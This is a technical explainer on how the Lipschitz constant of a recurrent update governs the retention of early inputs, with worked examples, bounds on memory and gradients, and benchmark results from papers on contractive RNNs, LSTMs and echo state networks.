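# Lipschitz constants of recurrent updates and the retention of early inputs

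## What is the Lipschitz constant of a recurrent update, and what are the three regimes?

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one item at a time and stores information about what it has read in a state, which is a fixed-size vector or matrix. At each step, it computes a new state from the old state and the current input, then discards the old state. The design dates from the 1980s, and language models such as Mamba and RWKV still use it because each step takes the same amount of computation however long the text is. A Transformer, the other main kind of language model, stores an entry for every past item and can access any of them later. A recurrent model keeps only its current state, so any information it retains about the first input must have passed through every later update.

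The Lipschitz constant of a recurrent update limits the factor by which a single update can stretch the distance between two states. Multiplying this limit over many steps gives only an upper bound on how strongly an early input can affect a later state.

### From one step to many

Write s_t for the state after step t, x_t for the input at that step and F for the state update, so that s_t = F(s_(t−1), x_t). The simplest example has a single number as its state:

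s_t = L s_(t−1) + x_t

With L = 0.9 and a starting state of 0, the inputs 1, 0, 0 produce the states 1, 0.9 and 0.81. The state is a running sum in which older inputs count for less.

To find out what a model retains, compare two runs that start from different states and then read the same inputs. The Lipschitz constant is the smallest number L for which

‖F(s, x) − F(s′, x)‖ ≤ L ‖s − s′‖

holds for every pair of states s and s′ and every input x, where ‖·‖ is ordinary Euclidean length. The same x appears in both terms on the left, so the inequality concerns the state alone. Zhou (2026), in *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling*, assumes such an inequality for recurrent models in general and applies it repeatedly. After one step the difference is at most L times the initial one. The second step starts from that difference and multiplies it by at most L again, and after T steps

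‖s_T − s_T′‖ ≤ L^T ‖s_0 − s_0′‖.

The same rule applies to differences between inputs. Take two sequences that agree everywhere except at step k. The two runs coincide up to step k − 1, then the differing inputs produce different states, s_k and s_k′. The difference between these states is the trace of x_k, which later updates stretch or shrink. Both runs receive the same inputs after step k, so the final difference is at most L^(T−k) ‖s_k − s_k′‖.

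The bound is exact for the scalar example. Unrolling the update gives s_T = L^T s_0 + L^(T−1) x_1 + … + L x_(T−1) + x_T, so an input from 100 steps ago reaches the current state multiplied by L^100. That factor is about 0.000027 for L = 0.9, exactly 1 for L = 1, and about 13,781 for L = 1.1.

How strongly an input first changes the state is separate from L. Katende (2025), in *A Learning Stability Profile for Finite-Dimensional Learning Dynamics*, represents this strength with its own constant, which multiplies the power of L. *BoBDeLaN* (2026), a paper on robot control, makes the same distinction. Contraction means that the effect of the starting state fades under a common input, and does not by itself measure sensitivity to different inputs. The update s_t = 0.9 s_(t−1) + 1000 x_t has the same L as before, although each input initially changes the state a thousand times as much. An input's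 effect therefore takes about 66 more steps to shrink to a given size, since 0.9^66 is roughly one thousandth.

### The regimes

The three regimes are L below 1, L equal to 1 and L above 1. Four terms describe them, because updates with L equal to 1 can behave very differently from one another. In the table, diag(a, b) is an update that multiplies the first number of a two-number state by a and the second by b, then adds the input.

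| Term | Condition | Example | Effect on differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractive | L < 1 | diag(0.9, 0.5) | All shrink at every step |
| Nonexpansive | L ≤ 1 | diag(1, 0) | None grows; some may shrink or vanish |
| Isometric | Every distance stays the same | A rotation | All persist unchanged |
| Expansive | L > 1 | diag(2, 0) | Some grow at some states; others may shrink or vanish |

The value of L alone determines what happens to early inputs only when it is below 1. L is an upper bound on how much an update stretches the differences between states, so when it is below 1 those differences shrink at every step and the traces of early inputs fade. When L = 1, differences can survive indefinitely, but they are guaranteed to do so only if the update is isometric, and not every update with L = 1 is. For example, the update diag(1, 0) has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but it is a projection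 that keeps the first number and erases the second in a single step. Zhou, who aims to bound the number of bits a state can hold, calls the whole case L = 1 "isometric" and cites orthogonal and unitary recurrences, which generalise rotations. The label is accurate for those recurrences but not for the projection.

An update with L = 1 can also lose information more gradually. The update s_t = tanh(s_(t−1)), which takes no input, has slope 1 at zero and a smaller slope everywhere else, so L = 1, but any two different states still move closer together at each step. Runs that start from 1 and from 0 are still about 0.12 apart after 100 steps. In the long run, the difference shrinks toward zero much more slowly than it would under any contractive update.

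We can conclude even less about retention when L is above 1. The update diag(2, 0) is expansive, with L = 2, because it doubles every difference in the first number of the state. But it also erases every difference in the second, so an early input that affected only the second number is lost completely.

### The Jacobian

A linear update stretches differences the same way at every state, but in a nonlinear update the stretching varies with the state and is described by the Jacobian J. J is the matrix of derivatives of each component of the new state with respect to each component of the old one. If two old states differ by a small δ, the new states differ by approximately Jδ. The operator norm ‖J‖ is the largest factor by which J lengthens any vector, and it equals the largest singular value of J.

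If the set of possible states is convex, meaning that it contains the straight segment between any two of its points, then L is the supremum of ‖J‖, the smallest number that ‖J‖ never exceeds over all states and inputs. L cannot be smaller, because a tiny difference in the most stretched direction grows by a factor of very nearly ‖J‖. L cannot be larger, because the update stretches each short piece of the segment from s′ to s by a factor of at most sup ‖J‖. The image of the segment is then a curve no longer than sup ‖J‖ times ‖s − s′‖, and the straight distance between its ends is no greater than its length. An appendix to *Computing Lipschitz Constants for Hydraulic Models of Water Distribution Networks* (2020) treats the relation for continuously differentiable functions. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) also states it for functions that have kinks but are differentiable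 almost everywhere.

Convexity matters because the argument uses the points between the two inputs. For example, a function could equal 0 on the interval from 0 to 1, equal 1 on the interval from 1.1 to 2, and be undefined elsewhere. Its derivative is zero wherever it exists, but the function's values at 1 and 1.1 differ by 1, so its Lipschitz constant is 1/0.1 = 10.

The classical recurrent network updates its state by h_t = tanh(W h_(t−1) + U x_t), where W and U are matrices of learned weights and tanh maps each component into the range from −1 to 1. Miller and Hardt (2019), in *Stable Recurrent Models*, bound its Lipschitz constant in two lines. The slope of tanh never exceeds 1, so applying it cannot increase a distance. The term Ux is the same in both runs and cancels, which leaves

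‖tanh(Wh + Ux) − tanh(Wh′ + Ux)‖ ≤ ‖W(h − h′)‖ ≤ ‖W‖ ‖h − h′‖.

So L is at most ‖W‖. The Jacobian of this update, diag(tanh′(Wh + Ux)) W, shows that the local stretch can be far below this bound. For a network with one unit and W = 1.5, the stretch is 1.5 when the argument of tanh is 0. When the argument is 2, the slope of tanh drops to about 0.07 and the stretch to about 0.11. The same network therefore expands differences at one state and nearly erases them at another, but L is only the largest stretch over all states.

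Some updates, such as that of the long short-term memory network (LSTM), have a finite L only on a restricted set of states. The LSTM multiplies part of its state, the cell vector c, by a gate, a factor between 0 and 1 that it computes from the input and the rest of the state. If two states have the same c but slightly different gates, the resulting products differ by the gate difference times c, which can be arbitrarily large if c is unbounded. Miller and Hardt show that bounded weights and inputs keep c bounded in an LSTM that starts from zero, so L is finite on the states the network can reach. Song (2026), in *The Cost of Long Memory*, likewise requires a bound on the Jacobian only within a set of states that the updates never leave.

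Modern linear recurrent and state-space layers are simpler in this respect because, as *Streaming Recurrent Memory* (2026) explains, they are linear in the state. The current input may select the matrix that multiplies the old state, but the old state does not affect the choice. The Jacobian of such a layer is the selected matrix, and L is the largest norm of that matrix over all inputs.

### The worst case and the actual path

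The stretch can change with every input, so L^T may be a poor guide to an actual run. *DPPM* (2026), a paper on memory for personalised language models, proves a finer version of the bound. It multiplies together a separate factor for each step, the largest norm of the Jacobian between the two states that the runs have reached. Suppose a scalar update multiplies the old state by 1.5 after one kind of input and by 0.5 after another, and the two kinds alternate. L is 1.5, and L^100 is about 4 × 10^17, but the actual factor over 100 steps is 0.75^50, about 0.0000006. The Lyapunov exponent, the average logarithmic growth per step along an actual run, is negative here although the update is expansive.

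A fixed matrix can produce the same mismatch. Let W have rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5). It sends the vector (0, 1) to (10, 0.5), so L is about 10. But each further multiplication by W brings in another factor of one half, and after 100 steps the largest entry of the product is about 1.6 × 10^−27. Differences can grow at first, but they eventually shrink toward zero. *BoBDeLaN* allows this initial growth in its definition of a contracting model by putting a constant K of 1 or more in front of the decaying power. The influence of the starting state still decays exponentially, as it does when L is below 1. This report calls an update contractive only when L is below 1, so it classifies W as expansive.

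### The same products read backwards

The Jacobian also governs what a recurrent network can learn. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ along the gradient of a loss E, a number that measures its errors. Backpropagation through time computes that gradient by following the chain of state updates from the end back to the beginning. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, write the gradient of the loss at step T as a sum with one term for each earlier step k:

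(∂E_T/∂s_T) (∂s_T/∂s_k) (∂⁺s_k/∂θ)

The first factor is the effect of the final state on the loss, and the last is the direct effect of the parameters on s_k, with s_(k−1) held fixed. The product of Jacobians between them, J_T J_(T−1) … J_(k+1), has norm at most L^(T−k). Applied to a small change in s_k, this product gives the resulting change in s_T. The same product carries the gradient at s_T back to s_k. *Time-Scale Coupling Between States and Parameters in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) also states that one set of Jacobians governs both the forward spread of a disturbance and the backward flow of the gradient.

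Gradients vanish when the terms for distant steps shrink exponentially towards zero. Training then loses the signal that links a current error to an early input, although the gradient as a whole need not be small, because recent steps still contribute. In the scalar example with L = 0.9, the term for a step 100 back is scaled by 0.000027, the same factor that scales the input itself. Gradients explode when the distant terms grow exponentially and outweigh the rest. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) describes vanishing gradients as a practical barrier to learning long-range dependencies unless one changes the architecture, while gradient clipping, which scales an overlong gradient down to a fixed length, can mitigate explosion.

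Miller and Hardt note that contractive models necessarily have vanishing gradients. These products can grow exponentially only if L is above 1, but an L above 1 does not guarantee that growth, as diag(2, 0) and the alternating factors illustrate. Pascanu and colleagues prove a result of this form for networks whose activation function has slope at most γ, which is 1 for tanh and 1/4 for the sigmoid. They state the condition as a largest eigenvalue of W below 1/γ, but the inequality in their proof requires the bound to hold for the norm of W, its largest singular value. The two can differ greatly. For example, the matrix with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5) has 0.5 as its only eigenvalue but a norm of about 10.

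When a linear layer uses the same matrix A at every step, the product of Jacobians is A^(T−k). *Parallel-in-Time Training of Recurrent Neural Networks for Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (2026) points out that gradient propagation then depends on neither the states nor the inputs, so one can control it in advance through the eigenvalues of A.

These figures assume exact arithmetic, where 0.9^T never reaches zero and 1.1^T grows without bound. A computer usually stores a number in floating-point form, as a fixed number of significant digits (the significand) times a power of two with a limited range of exponents. It therefore rounds most results, to about seven decimal digits in the common 32-bit format, and cannot represent numbers whose magnitude is too large or too close to zero.

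## How fast does a contractive update forget, and when does that matter?

Under a contractive update, an early input's effect on the state shrinks at every step but may never reach exactly zero. We therefore need a tolerance, a size below which a difference between two states no longer matters, to say that the model has forgotten an input. Given a tolerance, we can use the Lipschitz constant L to calculate a number of recent inputs that is enough to reproduce the state within that tolerance.

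### The window of recent inputs

Miller and Hardt calculate this number by comparing a contractive model with a truncated copy of itself. The copy starts from the zero state k steps before step t and reads only the last k inputs to produce its state at step t. The k needed for the two states to differ by at most e depends on two more constants. L_x limits the effect of the input, so that ‖F(s, x) − F(s, x′)‖ ≤ L_x ‖x − x′‖, and B_x is the greatest length an input can have. The full model also starts from the zero state, and F(0, 0) = 0, which one can arrange by subtracting a constant.

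The first step is to bound the state itself. Going from F(0, 0) to F(s_(t−1), x_t) changes the state and the input, and each change has a limited effect:

‖s_t‖ ≤ L ‖s_(t−1)‖ + L_x B_x.

Repeating this gives the series L_x B_x (1 + L + L² + …), so no state is longer than L_x B_x / (1 − L). At step t − k the copy is at zero, so the two models are at most that far apart. They then read the same k inputs, and each one shrinks the difference by at least the factor L. At step t the difference is at most

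L^k L_x B_x / (1 − L),

which is no more than e whenever

k ≥ log(L_x B_x / ((1 − L) e)) / log(1/L).

With L_x B_x = 1, the formula gives these windows:

| L | k for e = 0.01 | k for e = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 66 | 110 |
| 0.99 | 917 | 1,375 |
| 0.999 | 11,508 | 16,111 |

As L approaches 1, the window grows slightly faster than 1/(1 − L). Requiring greater accuracy lengthens the window much less, because the tolerance appears only inside the logarithm.

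If every input equals 1, the state of the scalar update s_t = L s_(t−1) + x_t approaches 1/(1 − L), so the update comes arbitrarily close to the bound. Inputs of varying sign partly cancel. If each input is +1 or −1 at random and L = 0.99, the root-mean-square difference falls below 0.01 after 654 steps instead of 917.

Miller and Hardt prove a similar result for training. Cutting backpropagation off after k steps changes the gradient by an amount of order k L^k, and the full and truncated models make nearly the same predictions after N training steps if k grows like log N. This guarantee is weaker than the first because it assumes a step size that shrinks as 1/t, which is faster than most practitioners use. In their simulations, the bound failed for constant step sizes. The required k also depends on a constant that can grow as 1/(1 − L)³.

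### Contractive networks as finite-window machines

A definite memory machine is an automaton whose output depends only on a fixed number of its most recent inputs. Hammer and Tiňo (2003) connected contractive networks with such machines in *Recurrent Neural Networks with Small Weights Implement Definite Memory Machines*, well before Miller and Hardt.

The update s_t = 0.5 s_(t−1) + 0.5 x_t, with inputs 0 or 1 and a starting state of 0, illustrates the correspondence. In binary, its state is 0.x_t x_(t−1) x_(t−2)…, so the latest input is the first digit after the point and each step moves the older digits one place to the right. All histories ending in 1 give a state between 0.5 and 1, and all those ending in 0, 1 give a state between 0.5 and 0.75. An output function that resolves the state only to within an eighth responds to roughly the last three inputs. The window is finite only because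 of this tolerance, since with unlimited precision the state would still contain the whole history.

Any contractive network groups histories in this way, even before training. Tiňo and Hammer, in *Architectural Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, find that networks initialised with small weights are biased towards Markov models, which predict the next symbol from a few recent ones. One can extract finite memory machines from these networks before training. Tiňo, Hammer and Bodén relate this to the considerable structure that researchers working on language had been surprised to find in the activations of recurrent units before learning. Orderly clusters in the state are therefore weak evidence that training has taught a network to remember.

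The restriction to a window limits what a network can compute. *Reservoir Memory Machines as Neural Computers* (2020) notes that recurrent networks in general can implement any finite state machine, and with rational weights can simulate a Turing machine, but that contractive reservoir networks, whose recurrent weights stay fixed, can do neither. For example, a machine that reports whether the number of 1s so far is odd needs only two states, but changing the first input changes every later answer, so no finite window is enough.

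Contraction also has a benefit, since Hammer and Tiňo prove that networks with a fixed L below 1 are probably approximately correct (PAC) learnable. This means that a finite number of examples, the same for every data distribution, is enough to come close to the best achievable error with high probability. Recurrent networks in general lack this property if inputs and precision are unrestricted.

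In *Unlearnable phases of matter*, Kumar, Zou and colleagues (2026) apply a version of the finite-window argument to the training gradient. They consider a contractive network that generates a string of bits one at a time. The product of its Jacobians over k steps shrinks exponentially with k, so they choose k large enough for the remainder to be negligible, for example at finite numerical precision, and set it to zero. Each term of the gradient then depends on at most k + 1 neighbouring bits.

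Suppose the training strings are random except that each contains an even number of 1s. If even one bit of a string is left out, the remaining bits look completely random, so a gradient built from short windows contains no information about the rule. Convolutional networks and Transformers also failed to learn global properties of this kind in experiments by Kumar and colleagues, so contraction is not the only obstacle.

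### When forgetting the starting state is useful

In some applications a designer wants the network to forget. *The "echo state" approach to analysing and training recurrent neural networks* (Jaeger, 2001) introduced a method that trains only the weights leading to the output units. The recurrent weights stay fixed, so the network's state has to be a dependable function of the input. *Echo State Networks as State-Space Models* (Singh and Raman, 2025) defines the echo state property as the requirement that, for any bounded input sequence, the distance between two runs from different starting states tends to zero. In the long run the state depends only on the input history.

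They study the update

s_t = (1 − λ) s_(t−1) + λ tanh(W s_(t−1) + U x_t + b),

where the leak λ lies between 0 and 1. Its Lipschitz constant is at most (1 − λ) + λ‖W‖, so ‖W‖ < 1 guarantees the property. A small leak slows the forgetting. For ‖W‖ = 0.9 the bound on L is 0.9 when λ = 1 and 0.99 when λ = 0.1. The leak scales the input as well, so L_x B_x drops from, say, 1 to 0.1, and the window for e = 0.01 grows from 66 steps to 688.

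The common practice of rescaling W until its largest eigenvalue is below 1 in absolute value does not guarantee this condition, although Singh and Raman describe it as a special case. For example, the matrix with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5) passes the eigenvalue test, but its norm is about 10.

Contraction is sufficient but not necessary for the echo state property. For example, the update s_t = tanh(s_(t−1)) has the property even though L = 1. When L is below 1, powers of L bound the influence of both the starting state and the early inputs, so a small L that quickly removes the influence of an arbitrary starting state also quickly removes that of the first few inputs.

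Forgetting matters little if recent inputs contain everything the task needs, as in many problems of estimating the state of a physical system. Andrieu, Bernard and colleagues (2026), in *Provable State Estimation with Recurrent Models*, trained networks on data from 27 km of driving in four buildings to correct the position that a service robot calculates from its wheel and motion sensors, which drifts over time. One network was an ordinary gated recurrent unit (GRU) with no constraint on L. When they ran two copies of the trained GRU on the same inputs from different starting states, the copies rapidly converged. A GRU-like network with contraction built in was more accurate, and its results varied much less across five training runs. The training loss measured accumulated drift over windows of only 50 steps, so it probably did little to encourage longer memory.

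Faster forgetting is not always better, even here. In the same paper's continuous-time theory, the difference between two runs shrinks like e^(−κt), where κ is a gain. A higher gain removes the starting error sooner, but it can amplify measurement noise and make the physical state harder to decode from the network's state. In a simulated oscillator with an unknown parameter, the estimation error fell as κ increased to about 2, then rose, for every decoder size tested.

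### What contraction cost on benchmark tasks

In 2019 Miller and Hardt measured what a network loses when training forces it to contract. They first trained single-layer RNNs and LSTMs without a constraint, using the settings that worked best for those networks. They then retrained with the same settings, but after every gradient step they adjusted the weights to satisfy a condition that guarantees contraction. For the RNN, this meant reducing any singular value of W that had reached 1. In the table, higher is better for the F1 score and lower is better for the other measures.

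| Task | RNN, unconstrained | RNN, constrained | LSTM, unconstrained | LSTM, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bach chorales (negative log-likelihood) | 8.9 | 8.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Labelling words in flight queries (F1) | 94.7 | 94.7 | 95.1 | 94.6 |
| Wikitext-2, words (perplexity) | 146.7 | 143.5 | 95.7 | 113.2 |
| Penn Treebank, characters (bits per character) | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

The constraint made almost no difference to the RNNs. Miller and Hardt reason that a contractive model cannot have long-term memory, so if it matches an unconstrained one, either the task does not require such memory or the unconstrained model has not acquired it. The first explanation is natural for the flight queries, since each input is a single short request. For language modelling, the RNN results don't show which explanation is right. The unconstrained LSTM did far better than either RNN on Wikitext-2,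 so both RNNs missed something learnable, which may or may not have involved longer memory.

Constraining the LSTMs did make them worse at language modeling. Perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per word, rose from 95.7 to 113.2, an increase of about 0.24 bits per word. Miller and Hardt call this gap small, but on characters the constrained LSTM lost half a bit per character, which erased its advantage over the RNN.

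Miller and Hardt's condition on the LSTM is much stricter than contraction requires, so it is hard to tell how much of this loss comes from contraction itself. If a forget gate can reach 0.9, the absolute values in each row of the matrix that feeds the old hidden state into that gate must add up to less than 0.01. The corresponding limits are 0.1 for the input and output gates and 0.025 for the new cell content. The condition nearly prevents the gates from using the hidden state. Miller and Hardt also report that their unconstrained language-model LSTMs contracted over blocks of about 80 to 100 steps on real text, which suggests that the constraint took away little of their long-range memory.

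A benefit from expansion doesn't have to come from memory. Unconstrained models trained on short stretches of music had an estimated L of about 3.5, and their likelihood improved. On longer stretches, L settled nearer 1.5 and the improvement disappeared.

These were small networks on small datasets. Later work supports the view that contraction need not hurt performance. In a doctoral thesis, Kozachkov obtained strong results with contraction-constrained networks on sequential CIFAR-10, in which the network reads a 32-by-32-pixel image as a sequence. This takes 1,024 steps if the network reads one pixel at a time. A contractive network can retain some influence from the first pixel over that many steps if L is close enough to 1, since 0.999^1023 is about 0.36.

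### Many decay rates in one state

The constant L reflects only the slowest-fading part of the state. When a state has several components, each can decay at its own rate, and the output can combine them. The influence of an input from j steps ago is then a weighted sum of exponentials in j, which may not look exponential over the range of j that matters.

For example, suppose the state has four components that decay by factors of 0.368, 0.905, 0.990 and 0.999 per step, and the output weights them by 2.3, 0.23, 0.023 and 0.0023. Their combined influence stays within about 25% of 1/j for every j from 1 to 1,000. The fast components produce the steep early part of the curve, and slower ones dominate as those decay. Eventually the slowest component decays too, and by j = 10,000 the combined influence is only about a thousandth of 1/j. The update is contractive, with L of about 0.999, so the truncation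 lemma still applies.

The example works because a power law is itself a continuous mixture of exponentials. Song uses the identity

j^(−α) = (1/Γ(α)) ∫ t^(α−1) e^(−jt) dt,

where the integral runs from 0 to infinity and Γ is the gamma function. Replacing the integral by a finite sum leaves one decaying component for each term. To match the power law up to lag N within a relative error η, the number of components has to grow only about as fast as log(1/η) times (log N + log(1/η)). Multiplying the range by ten therefore adds a roughly constant number of components.

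Song then asks how large a state is necessary. The task is to predict the next value of a time series when the best prediction weights the value from j steps ago by c j^(−α), with α above 1. The error τ is the extra mean squared error compared with that best prediction. For linear states, the smallest sufficient dimension grows as log²(1/τ). The logarithm is squared because a smaller error requires the sum of exponentials to match the weights more closely at each lag and over a longer range N, since lags beyond N contribute an error of order N^(1−2α). Reducing τ from 10^(−3) to 10^(−6) roughly quadruples the required dimension.

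A matching lower bound shows that no linear state does fundamentally better. The weights of an r-dimensional linear state can be arranged in a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the weight for lag i + j − 1, and this matrix has rank at most r. Any matrix of that rank differs from the corresponding matrix for the power law by an error at least on the order of e^(−C√r). The theorem assumes that the series' power spectrum is bounded above and away from zero, though Song proves the same growth for one standard family with an unbounded spectrum.

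### How close to L = 1 long memory must come

The logarithmic scaling assumes that the decay rates can approach 1 as the state grows. If L is fixed instead, extra components eventually stop helping. Song proves this for nonlinear updates too, under three conditions: the update is contractive; the inputs are white noise (independent Gaussian values), so later inputs carry no information about earlier ones; and fixed constants K and M limit how strongly the input changes the state and the state changes the output.

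Under these conditions the average linear response of the output to the input from j steps ago is at most M K L^(j−1), for j of 2 or more. The target response is c j^(−α), which decays more slowly than any exponential. From some lag onward the model's response must therefore be less than half the target, and the mismatch at all later lags adds up to an error that no state size can remove. The crossing comes after roughly log(1/(1 − L))/(1 − L) steps. Up to a constant, the resulting error is at least

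[(1 − L) / log(e/(1 − L))]^(2α−1),

where e is now the base of natural logarithms. For α = 1.5 the exponent is 2, so an error bound a hundred times smaller requires 1 − L to be about ten times smaller, apart from the logarithm.

Closeness to 1 is necessary but not sufficient, because an update can be almost isometric and still store the wrong information. The fixed limits K and M also matter, because an output function that could amplify the state without limit could read even very faint traces unless noise or rounding prevented it. Song also points out that models whose contraction varies with the input, such as Mamba, can fall outside the theorem. Unlike white noise, text often repeats earlier information, which gives a model a second chance to read it.

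Song's experiments separate the effect of L from that of the power law. At a fixed L, a linear model with a diagonal update matrix learned three targets from sequences of 64 steps. At the largest state size, it left about 0.0007% of the variance unexplained for an exponential that decayed at rate L, 1.1% for the power law, and 4.5% for an exponential that decayed more slowly than L. The slow exponential was harder than the power law, and widening the state did not help the model learn it. When Song moved L towards 1, the diagonal model's error on the power law kept falling, while a gated nonlinear model's error levelled off above zero.

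How much such a limit hurts performance depends on what the task measures. For fractional noise, a common statistical model of long memory with a strength d between 0 and 1/2, Song shows that predicting from the last N values instead of the infinite past raises the error variance by a fraction of about d²/N. With d = 0.4 and N = 100, the increase is 0.16%, which would be barely noticeable in an average over many predictions. But if the machine that tracks whether the number of 1s is odd loses one early bit, every later answer is a guess.

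## How can a network hold one bit indefinitely?

To hold one bit, a network needs two distinguishable states that both survive every later update. The simplest case is a network that receives the same input x at every step, such as a blank symbol, and has two different fixed points a and b under it, so that F(a, x) = a and F(b, x) = b. Then

‖a − b‖ = ‖F(a, x) − F(b, x)‖ ≤ L ‖a − b‖,

and L must be at least 1. A contractive model therefore has at most one fixed point for each input. Varying the inputs does not help, because any two runs that share them still converge, and no output function of limited precision can tell the runs apart for ever.

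*Beyond exploding and vanishing gradients* (Ribeiro, Tiels and colleagues, 2020) reports this limit in networks trained to turn a constant input into a sine wave of a matching frequency. Under a constant input, a contractive network settles into one state, so it cannot keep oscillating. The contractive LSTM had a final mean squared error of 0.49, about the same as a network that always outputs zero, while an ordinary LSTM reached 0.0048.

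An update with L = 1 can hold a bit but can't correct errors caused by noise. Let m be the midpoint between the fixed points a and b. If L = 1, then F(m, x) is no farther from a or b than m is. Only m itself is that close to both, so m is also a fixed point. The same argument applies to every other point on the segment between a and b, so if noise pushes the state part of the way from a towards b, the state stays there. If the set of possible states is convex, two separate attractors, each of which pulls nearby states back, therefore require L above 1.

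The limit on contractive updates assumes that both runs receive the same inputs, so it may not apply to a model that reads its own output. The update s_t = 0.5 s_(t−1) + 0.5 x_t is contractive, but if x_t is the sign of s_(t−1), the states 1 and −1 both persist. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that a language model constrained to be contractive in training may still have long-term memory when it generates text, since each word it produces becomes its next input.

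### A latch with one unit

The update

s_t = tanh(2 s_(t−1) + x_t)

contracts around two attractors without contracting everywhere. With no input it has three fixed points, at 0 and at about ±0.957. Its slope at zero is 2, so states near zero move away from it. At the other two fixed points the slope is about 0.17, so errors there shrink roughly sixfold at each step. Every positive state ends up at 0.957 and every negative one at −0.957, and the sign of the state is the stored bit.

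A fixed point under a constant input x satisfies x = artanh(s) − 2s. For positive s, the right-hand side has a minimum of about −0.53, at s = 1/√2. If x is below this minimum, no positive fixed point remains and the state eventually changes sign. A constant input of −0.5 moves the state from 0.957 to about 0.80 and holds it there, and the state returns to 0.957 once the input stops. A constant input of −0.6 flips the bit after 12 steps, and an input of −1 flips it after 3. Flipping it in one step requires an input below about −1.92.

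Larger trained networks also store bits this way. In the flip-flop task, a pulse of +1 or −1 sets a bit, which the network must report until the next pulse. *From Redundancy to Minimality* (2026) describes small networks trained to hold two or three bits at once. Their memories are stable fixed points, and the pulses move the state from one to another. Saddles, which are fixed points that attract in some directions and repel in others, lie between the memories.

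### Why a protected bit is hard to learn

Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, studied the same latch with a general weight w in place of 2. It has two attractors whenever w is above 1. They also proved a general result about how much noise an attractor can absorb. Suppose that, within a distance d of the path the state would follow without noise, each update multiplies differences by at most λ, where λ is below 1. If the state has strayed by at most d and the next input adds a disturbance no larger than (1 − λ)d, the new deviation is at most

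λd + (1 − λ)d = d.

The state can stay this close to the path for any number of steps, and a smaller λ lets it withstand more noise. But the contraction that protects the bit also makes the gradient vanish as the number of steps T grows, because the derivative of the state after T steps with respect to the initial state is at most λ^T.

The table shows the conflict for three weights. The gradient factor is for a state that sits at one of the attractors.

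| w | Stable states | Slope there | Constant input needed to flip the bit | Gradient factor over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | ±0.50 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1.25 | ±0.71 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 7 × 10^−5 |
| 2 | ±0.957 | 0.17 | 0.53 | 3 × 10^−16 |

The memory does not fade. With w = 2, two runs that have stored opposite bits stay about 1.9 apart forever. But a gradient measures only the effect of small changes, and a small change to a latched state dies out. The gradient with respect to an early input is therefore close to zero, even though a larger change to that input would have stored the other bit.

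In a 1994 experiment, Bengio and colleagues tried to train the one-unit latch by backpropagation through time. The first three inputs were adjustable, with separate values for two classes, and the remaining inputs were random noise. The final state had to be near 0.8 for one class and −0.8 for the other. With sequences of 20 steps and 18 runs per setting, training rarely succeeded if the noise was strong or the initial weight was small. In a second test, the weight was fixed at 1.25 and the noise variance at 0.2, so only the early inputs had to be learned, but success still became very rare as the sequences grew longer. At that weight, a constant input of 0.08 is enough to flip the latch, while the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.45, so the noise could erase the bit even if the early inputs had stored it.

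Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1996), in *LSTM Can Solve Hard Long Time Lag Problems*, showed that good weights for such a task were not rare. In their version, the first input was 1 or −1 and the rest was noise. They drew weights at random until a network classified every training sequence correctly. A network with three parameters needed 22 draws on average for sequences of 500 to 600 steps. They add that guessing might be less successful with other input codings or kinds of noise. Still, the result suggests that when the weights are free to change, the difficulty is in following the gradient, not in the network's capacity to store a bit.

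The 1994 theorem applies to information stored in attractors that contract. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's LSTM instead stores information in a unit connected to itself with a fixed weight of 1, so errors passed back through that connection neither shrink nor grow. The unit does not correct disturbances, so an input gate learns to keep irrelevant inputs out.

### Two early symbols in a long sequence

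Ribeiro and colleagues compared three kinds of network on a task that requires remembering two bits. Each sequence consisted mostly of the distractor symbols a, b, c and d. One relevant symbol, p or q, appeared between positions 10 and 18, and another between positions 40 and 49. At the end, the network had to output which of the four ordered pairs had appeared. Longer sequences kept the relevant symbols in the same position ranges and only increased the delay before the output.

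The contractive LSTM used Miller and Hardt's constraint. The third network had an orthogonal recurrent weight matrix, which preserves vector lengths. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.25.

| Sequence length | LSTM | Contractive LSTM | Orthogonal network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.999 |
| 300 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.995 |
| 500 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.970 |

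The contractive LSTM solved the task at length 100, but its accuracy rose very slowly over thousands of passes through the training data. The two-fixed-point argument rules out only indefinite storage, so it does not explain the failure at length 200. With L = 0.99, about a fifth of a difference between two states could remain after 150 steps. Vanishing gradients and the strictness of Miller and Hardt's constraint are more likely causes of the failure.

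Ribeiro and colleagues looked for attractors by holding the input constant and recording where the state settled at different stages of training on sequences of length 100. The contractive LSTM had a single fixed point for each input by construction. The ordinary LSTM acquired additional fixed points under the relevant symbol p, which probably helped it store the answer. Under the distractor b it developed an oscillation, which they consider spurious because b doesn't affect the answer. The orthogonal network had a cloud of fixed points that moved during training but did not appear or disappear. Ribeiro and colleagues believe its output layer learned to weight these points differently.

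The ordinary LSTM's results depended heavily on the random seed. With identical settings, accuracy under one seed jumped abruptly to a high level on both training and validation data. Another seed produced a network that slowly passed 90% on the training data but did no better than chance on the validation data. The sharp drop between lengths 200 and 300 is therefore weak evidence of a fixed limit on the LSTM's memory. An LSTM that stores the bits in attractors could in principle keep them for any number of steps, so the failures at 300 and 500 are more likely failures of training.

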